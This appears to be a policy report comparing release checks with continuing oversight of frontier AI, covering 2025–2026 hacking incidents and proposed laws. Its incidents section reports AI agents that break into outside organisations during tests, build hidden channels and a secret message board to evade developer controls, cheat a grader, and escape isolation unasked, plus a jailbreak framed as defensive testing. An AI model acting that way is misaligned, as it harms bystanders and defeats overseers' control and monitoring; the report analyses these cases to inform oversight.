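Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company instead of running their own copies. As Stein and colleagues point out, the cloud company still processes the requests and could monitor them. Surveillance becomes much harder when thousands of people run private copies.

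| Step in the plan | Copy on a cloud company's servers | Copy on a private machine |
|---|---|---|
| Log use and count conversations | The cloud company can do it, but the developer usually can't | Fails: the number of downloads doesn't show how people use the copies |
| Notice a rising rate of misuse | The cloud company can look for it among its own customers | Fails: the developer has only outside reports |
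| Retest when new tools appear | The developer can test the original model | The developer can test the original but not every altered copy |
| Tell the regulator | Both companies can | The developer can report only what it learns from tests and outsiders |
| Correct the problem | The cloud company can install a new version or remove the old one | Fails unless the user chooses to update |

Open weights have one advantage for surveillance. A downloaded file stays the same unless someone alters it, and anyone can use its content hash to check that it matches the version the developer tested. Silent updates become a problem again when a cloud company alters the model before offering it. Abraham and Bucknall, who excluded open-weight models that no company hosts, found that Together AI stated the numerical precision at which it ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, while another host, Groq,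 did not. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers.

A law could still require the developer of an open-weight model to accept outside reports, retest the model when people find new ways of using it, and publish warnings and safer versions. It could require cloud companies to monitor the copies they host. But these duties would work least well against attackers, who are legislators' main worry, because an attacker could avoid monitoring by using a private copy.

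## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about each kind of duty

The year of surveillance described above was invented, but enough real incidents have occurred since September 2025 to ask which duties would have helped. In one of the five below, outsiders misused a product already on sale. In the other four, a company's own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got into other organisations' systems, apparently while the company was training or testing them.

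### Who noticed, and when

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the users were almost certainly a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They tried to break into about 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign, closing accounts and warning victims as it went, and published its account on 13 November.

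The incidents of 2026 came to light out of order because one disclosure prompted searches that uncovered others. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack, told law enforcement, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July. Sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say the FBI knew about the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

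Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It started on 23 July, and by the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, with the earliest cases in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company notified them on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

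OpenAI searched its records and found that one of its agents had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved some non-public data. The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time, while the agent was researching medical spending. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model at the time. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The Australian government made the breach public on 24 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

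A journalist's investigation revealed the fifth case. Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki in May. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after the report, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

In the table, "inferred" marks a judgement drawn from the public accounts. Companies, officials or journalists supplied the other entries.

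| Incident | Stage | Who noticed | Time until public disclosure | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Public use | Anthropic | About two months after detection | Law not yet in force; probably not (inferred) |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April 2026 | Testing | Anthropic, in a later review | Three to four months for the earliest | No |
| German wiki, May 2026 | Training or testing (inferred) | OpenAI employees, reportedly | Three to four months | No |
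| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Testing | OpenAI, in a later review | 97 days | No (inferred) |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Testing | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Five days (Hugging Face); ten days (OpenAI) | No, according to the state |

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

SB 53's reporting duty mostly applies when there has been death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, and none of these incidents is known to have caused any of the three. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported for the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the state did not think the Hugging Face attack met the threshold. The law didn't cover the German or Anthropic incidents either, or similar ones at Meta.

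The espionage campaign happened before SB 53 took effect and would probably have fallen outside it anyway. Anthropic described stolen data, not harm on the scale of the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the attackers made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking operation. A court might well call those decisions meaningful human oversight, which would take the attack outside SB 53's provision on cyberattacks.

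The Hugging Face incident is more open to argument. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, applies only when a model deceives its developer in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill, so the attorney general could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply and that agents which built hidden channels to get around OpenAI's controls had deceived the company. OpenAI could answer that breaking through a control is different from deceiving the people who set it. The state would also have to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk.

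State officials evidently did not take that route. The attorney general instead subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026) and later sued under a general law on business practices.

SB 1047 might have produced a much earlier report, because its definition of an incident did not require anyone to be hurt. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower law. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

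### Which duties would have saved time

The Medicare breach is the best case for comparing monitoring with incident reporting, because the dates of each delay are known. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes them from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, at least 29 days later, it emailed the agency that runs Medicare.

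A duty to notify victims within 72 hours would have removed at least 26 of those 83 days. Monitoring the agent as it worked could have removed as many as 54. Without monitoring, the 72 hours would not have started until August, so both duties would have been needed to get the warning to Australia in June.

A report to the right authority would also have helped. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found the email almost 36 hours later. They took until 15 September to confirm the problem, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it until 19 September. SB 53 would not have solved this even with a broader definition of an incident, because under it developers report to a Californian agency and don't have to tell the victim.

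Later events suggest that faster notice is practical. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitored models in real time during tests and had therefore been able to tell the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Monitoring did not prevent that hack, and the faster notice can't all be due to it, because OpenAI had also decided to notify victims before it fully understood an incident and was under heavy public pressure.

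The next table compares each incident against four duties. "None" in the second column means a report published at release would have made no difference.

| Incident | Release report | Monitoring of customers' use | Monitoring of training and tests | Duty to notify victims and the state within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Little or none (inferred) | Anthropic detected the campaign and closed accounts | Not applicable | Small: Anthropic was already warning victims (inferred) |
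| Anthropic's three breaches | None (inferred) | Not applicable | Earlier discovery, according to Anthropic | Small: Anthropic gave notice about three days after finding them (inferred) |
| German wiki | None (inferred) | Not applicable (inferred) | Unclear, since employees reportedly knew | Large: an end to weeks of silence (inferred) |
| Medicare portal | None (inferred) | Not applicable | Discovery up to 54 days sooner (inferred) | Notice at least 26 days sooner (inferred) |
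| Hugging Face | None (inferred) | Not applicable | Warning more than a day before the breach, according to OpenAI | Perhaps a warning in late May, if near misses counted (inferred) |

Monitoring customers' use was clearly valuable in the espionage case, but it limited the campaign only after the attackers had got into some of their targets. Anthropic did this monitoring without any American law requiring it, so a legal duty would have made a difference only at a company that watched its customers less closely.

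OpenAI says that, in the Hugging Face case, the monitoring software it had in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The software reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI ran it on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the July tests. While investigating, OpenAI also improved its monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behaviour. If the August version includes those improvements, the July version might have done worse.

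OpenAI had also received warnings without any new software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's technical report as admitting that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but it did not make the significance clear to the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July. Those people repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed. A duty to monitor would have achieved little here without a duty to act on what the monitoring found. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the relevant activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

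Searching old records for incidents is expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company might have avoided some of that work if it had monitored all its tests from the start.

### Harm from models that nobody has released

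The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for both sides of the debate over release documents and post-market surveillance. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report for the research model that did most of the damage, because it never intended to release the model. Surveillance of the kind used for medicines would have meant searching customers' conversations, but no customer was involved. The Medicare break-in and at least one of Anthropic's three breaches also involved unreleased models.

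SB 53's safety frameworks and quarterly summaries cover risks from internal use. But a developer that has not assessed the risk of a hacking test has no assessment of it to summarize, and it is unclear whether "internal use" includes testing.

A more suitable model for this stage is a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses. It needs sealed rooms, alarms and a rule about whom to call after a leak, even if it never sells a vaccine. Similarly, a developer would need to isolate its tests, monitor them and report escapes. Anthropic's breaches show why isolation matters. The company and its testing contractor each misunderstood the arrangements, and a test environment that should have been offline was connected to the internet.

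Supporters of lifecycle duties can fairly say that their proposals were always meant to include development. But the detailed duties borrowed from medicine start once a product is on the market, so they would have to be extended to cover development. OpenAI now supports part of that extension. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that SB 53 require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for attacks on third parties. OpenAI had already imposed such monitoring on its more capable models, so the requirement would be less of a burden for it than it might be for a rival that had not.

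### What the tests missed

Readers of a release report would have learned very little about the danger from the score on OpenAI's hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had secretly set up. A test with only solvable tasks might therefore never have revealed how far the agents would go when stuck.

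Many of the models already had the right answer, which they had found by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would also check how they had found it. The extra days of hacking did not raise their scores. A report giving only the results could have omitted the models' readiness to attack bystanders and overstated their skill, because the grader accepted answers found by cheating.

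Good test results are also weak evidence of how a model will behave with customers if it behaves well only when it detects a test. The reverse happened in Anthropic's breaches, where models that reached real companies mostly treated them as part of the exercise because Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access.

The three models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

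- **Opus 4.7**, the oldest, recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and did not stop for that reason.
- **Mythos 5** noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- **An unreleased research model** stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though it had already broken in.

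Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern here but warns against relying on it, because these were three separate accidents, not a controlled comparison. A model's actions can mislead testers in two ways. It may refuse to do harm because it has recognized the test, or do harm because it believes no real person will suffer. A model can also wrongly believe this after release. The spies of 2025, for example, told Claude that their attack was defensive security testing.

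Tests run with a model's safeguards switched off can greatly exaggerate what the model will do for ordinary users. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Tests without safeguards are a better guide to what a model might do for someone who gets past the safeguards, as the spies did.

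### What the tests caught

Some tests did reveal dangers before the public had access to a model. In April 2026, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send him a message. It succeeded, then, without being asked, found a way to reach the wider internet. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos that month. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that results like this one influenced the decision.

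After July, OpenAI also quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on models it planned to release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Defenders of early checks can point out that the company learned all this before any customer had the research model, and that it accepted delays as a result.

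This success is uncomfortable, though, because the test revealed the danger by letting it happen to another company. The quarantined model was never meant for sale, so its quarantine is weaker evidence that a test can stop a release than the delays to models that were meant for sale. OpenAI also presents all these steps as its own decisions.

### The cases that nobody has disclosed

Five cases are too few to estimate how often such incidents happen, and they are not a random sample, since a company that never looked would have none to report. Most of the 2026 cases became known because the attack on Hugging Face was public and led two companies to search their test records. If those companies had searched customers' accounts as thoroughly, misuse after release might have made up more than one case in five.

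Victims can't be relied on to reveal incidents that developers don't report. Kwon agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, far more than the public has heard about in any detail. Anthropic, however, told the same inquiry that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

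SB 53 will not provide a fuller public record. Companies' incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may leave out trade secrets. The yearly totals due from 2027 will count only incidents that meet the law's narrow definition, which probably excludes all five incidents.

The sample also includes only models running on computers where someone kept records. It contains no attacks using a private copy of an open-weight model, and probably wouldn't even if such attacks were common, because the developer would have had no logs to search.

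## Proposals that combine release checks with continuing oversight

Legislators can require both checks before a model's release and supervision afterward, as several proposals from 2026 would. These proposals draw on six designs, which differ in what triggers a check, who carries it out, what consequences can follow and what it costs.

| Design | What triggers a check | Who checks | What can follow | Main cost |
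|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular audit | The calendar | An outside auditor | Published findings; fines for broken promises | Fees and staff time, even when nothing has changed |
| Reassessment | A substantial change to the model, or new evidence | Developer, auditor or government | New safeguards or a new report | Repeated testing; disputes over what counts as substantial |
| Staged release | A plan to give more people access | Government or early users | A delay before the next stage | Everyone else waits |
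| Order to correct or suspend | Evidence of serious danger | A regulator or judge | Restriction or withdrawal | Users lose a service, perhaps by mistake |
| General duty of care | A danger the company should have foreseen | Usually a court | Fines, damages or an injunction | Nobody knows in advance how much care is enough |
| Supervision of the company | The company's size or spending | A regulator or evaluator with lasting access | Whatever powers the law provides | Permanent staff on both sides |

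The designs work best together. A company may ignore a fault that an auditor finds if nobody can order a correction. Officials who can suspend models can't use that power well unless someone tells them which models are dangerous.

### Early access for the government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency with cybersecurity expertise, decides which models qualify. Participating developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

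This staged release could let operators of critical infrastructure use the model to find flaws in their own systems before criminals get it. But the order gives the government no power to delay the next stage if it objects to what it finds. The order also rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it imposes no duties on developers once a model is public.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis of the order, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14. The scheme is nominally voluntary, but TechTarget, a technology news site, warned that businesses with federal contracts might be unofficially required to take part.

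### Mandatory review by the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Reviewers would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

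A developer could generally deploy the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, so the bill comes close to requiring pre-release approval. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. How often that happened would depend on the NSA's workload. Suppose five developers each submit six new or modified models a year, and each review needs ten specialists. If every review takes 30 days, the agency will have two or three under way at any time and need roughly 25 specialists. If every review takes 60 days, it will have about five under way and need roughly 50.

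The review would repeat after each substantial modification, so it would continue in a limited way after release. Discoveries by users wouldn't trigger a new review, at least in MeriTalk's account. If people found a way around a model's safeguards four months after release and the developer changed nothing, the NSA wouldn't review the model again.

### Audits and reassessment in the FRONTIER Act

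The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, keeps SB 53's main documents, including the safety framework and the report due at release, but would require much more after release. An outside auditor would check every year whether each large developer had followed its framework, much as in Illinois. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which SB 53 does not provide for.

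The largest developers would face a second, more demanding check. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its framework, monitoring and fixes were good enough, for released models and for those in internal use. The process would run as follows:

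1. At least every six months, the evaluator sends a report to the company and the department at the same time, listing weaknesses and recommended corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the evaluator what it has done or plans to do.
3. Within another seven days, the evaluator says whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department a summary that includes the evaluator's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

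If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the evaluator would have seven days to say so, rather than waiting for the next report. That would cover the safeguard failure in month four that the NSA's review would miss. The department could also order an extra assessment, for example after an incident.

The bill is also stricter than SB 53 about changes to a model. Adding a feature, letting users fine-tune the model or releasing its weights could each count as a substantial modification. The department would write the criteria, whereas under SB 53 each developer describes its own.

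Each violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. The hypothetical company described earlier could save $5 million a year by quietly dropping a weekly review it had promised. If a court treated the lapse as one continuing violation and imposed the maximum fine, a year without the reviews would cost the company $365 million. Even with only a 2 percent chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be $7.3 million, so keeping the promise would be cheaper. Yearly audits should make the chance of being caught considerably higher.

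The standard evaluators would apply is less reassuring, because a model would meet it if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and carries a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model would pass a simple comparison, though many people would refuse that gamble. The department could set stricter requirements for assessments, but the definition suggests this kind of trade-off.

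The bill also leaves unclear whether a company would have to follow the evaluator's advice. It sets fines for failing to respond to a report but leaves the rules on mandatory correction to later regulations. Evaluators would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would give them less reason to be careful. However, the department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models that evaluator had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act.

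Companies would pay for the audits, but the government would also need money. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the broader draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is about 36 times what California's governor proposed for SB 53 in its first full budget. The FRONTIER Act has no section funding the center.

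### Who could stop a model

Audits lead to prompt action only if somebody can stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

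An order could apply to only some users or uses. For instance, the Secretary could switch off a model's hacking tools for new customers and leave everything else running. Limiting an order this way makes it easier to act on uncertain evidence, because a mistaken order would do less damage.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a similar mix of release reports, incident reporting and regular reviews by registered evaluators. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. This requirement protects companies better against a hasty or politically motivated order, but it could delay an urgent halt by days.

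Anthropic has a stake in this question because the export control directive of June 2026 restricted two of its models. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the directive required export licences after researchers found that people could bypass the models' safeguards. So the government already has some power over a released model, though Congress didn't design it for this purpose. Anthropic's draft would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only federal way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

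The word "imminent" limits what officials could do about the incidents they learn of. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report stolen weights, a loss of control or serious deception within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. A string of smaller break-ins might justify an extra assessment without ever justifying a suspension.

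### A general duty of care

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September Reuters report on a broader rule under negotiation in the Senate. The draft, by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published any text.

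A duty of care requires a company to be careful enough in the circumstances, without listing the steps it must take. A developer might therefore breach the duty by ignoring warning signs in its logs, just as it would by skipping its tests. This flexibility is useful when methods change quickly, but it also recreates the uncertainty that companies disliked in SB 1047. And because the reported duty concerns how companies design products, the final text might do little about problems that appear later.

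The senators hadn't settled who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz said he would like a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### Supervising companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for supervising frontier AI developers in a similar way to banks, whose regulators oversee the whole bank and not just each new type of account. This approach suits dangers that arise before release, such as a model breaking into computer systems during testing, because the regulator's authority doesn't depend on the company having anything on sale.

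Deciding which companies to cover is difficult. The FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or a yearly audit. Anthropic's June policy framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover that laboratory if its models were large enough, because the framework requires either $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending.

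Governments can also regulate AI companies through purchasing rules. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill under which the largest AI suppliers to the Defense Department would report on their security, recertify the information every 90 days and give notice of acute national security risks within 72 hours. Because these duties would depend on a contract, they would continue regardless of when the supplier released a model. But they would concern theft, spying and sabotage more than misuse by ordinary customers.

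Australia's plan also centres on the company. On 10 November, after the break-in at its Medicare portal, the government announced six obligations for developers of the most advanced models. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) lists them as security controls, management of serious risks, independent evaluation, rapid notice of incidents, published frameworks and regular updates to safety practices. A new regulator would enforce them. Most sound like continuing duties, but the government hasn't published a bill or said whether evaluations must take place before release.

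Some companies have accepted supervision voluntarily. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI also committed to embedding evaluators. On 29 September, these two companies and four others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

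### Where the proposals stand

Of the seven main proposals, only the executive order and the accord are in effect, and developers can stay out of both.

| Proposal | Status | What triggers a check | Who checks | What can follow | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | In force; participation voluntary | Planned release of a model with advanced hacking abilities | NSA and other agencies | Advice; early access for trusted partners | Up to 30 days of waiting |
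| American AI Security Act | Bill | First release or a substantial modification | NSA | Release generally waits for the developer to follow recommendations | 30 to 60 days of waiting; government specialists |
| Senate draft | Unpublished draft | Planned release; a duty of care | Unsettled | Government could block some releases | Legal uncertainty |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Release, the calendar, new evidence or an incident | Auditors, licensed evaluators and the Commerce Department | Daily fines; temporary suspension | Continuous evaluation, paid for by the largest developers |
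| Anthropic's bill | Private draft | New models, regular reviews or an incident | Registered evaluators | A judge could halt the model | Regular evaluation; time in court |
| White House Accord | Signed; voluntary | The company's own commitment | Internal staff and an external auditor | Nothing enforceable | Auditing and internal controls |
| Australian plan | Announcement | Developing the most advanced models | Independent evaluators and a new regulator | Penalties, not yet set | A new regulator; evaluations |

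If Congress doesn't pass the American bills before they lapse in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, though a Republican president could still veto their bills. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several rival ideas, including a proposal to let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House and wants independently verified safety standards.

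Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that call for "continuous" testing by government and third parties. An aide suggested that national security experts test whether models can help with weapons, while outside testers check whether agents deceive their operators or escape. That would make sensible use of scarce government specialists.

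A federal law could also remove some state duties. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, must act on AI because it is so important to national security and foreign relations. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the June draft would turn the minimum standard for state laws into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws than that draft, but it would still displace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

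### Toward approval or toward continuing duties

The executive order and the American AI Security Act add government testing before release, and the Senate draft would add a power to block a release. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and Australia's plan put more weight on continuing duties, though all three keep published documents of some kind. The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed and would change the period after release the most, but it relies on an evaluator to judge whether a developer's monitoring is adequate rather than specifying what the developer must look for in its logs.

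The main objection to mandatory review before release is that it delays useful models, while competitors abroad may not have to wait at all. Gottheimer replies that his bill "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation", and its deadlines would limit each delay to 60 days. This answer is fair for a major new model but weaker for frequent updates, because an urgent safety repair might count as a substantial modification and have to wait for review.

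Continuing oversight faces the opposite objection, that it may come too late. Supporters can reply that the FRONTIER Act's evaluators would examine models in internal use, so they might find a danger months before release, in time for the Secretary to stop the release. This safeguard works only if the evaluator recognizes the danger and the Secretary considers it imminent.

The reply is least convincing for open-weight models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish a model's weights at the same time as its report on the risks. A later emergency order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights. An NSA review before release would at least let officials object while the developer still held the only copy.
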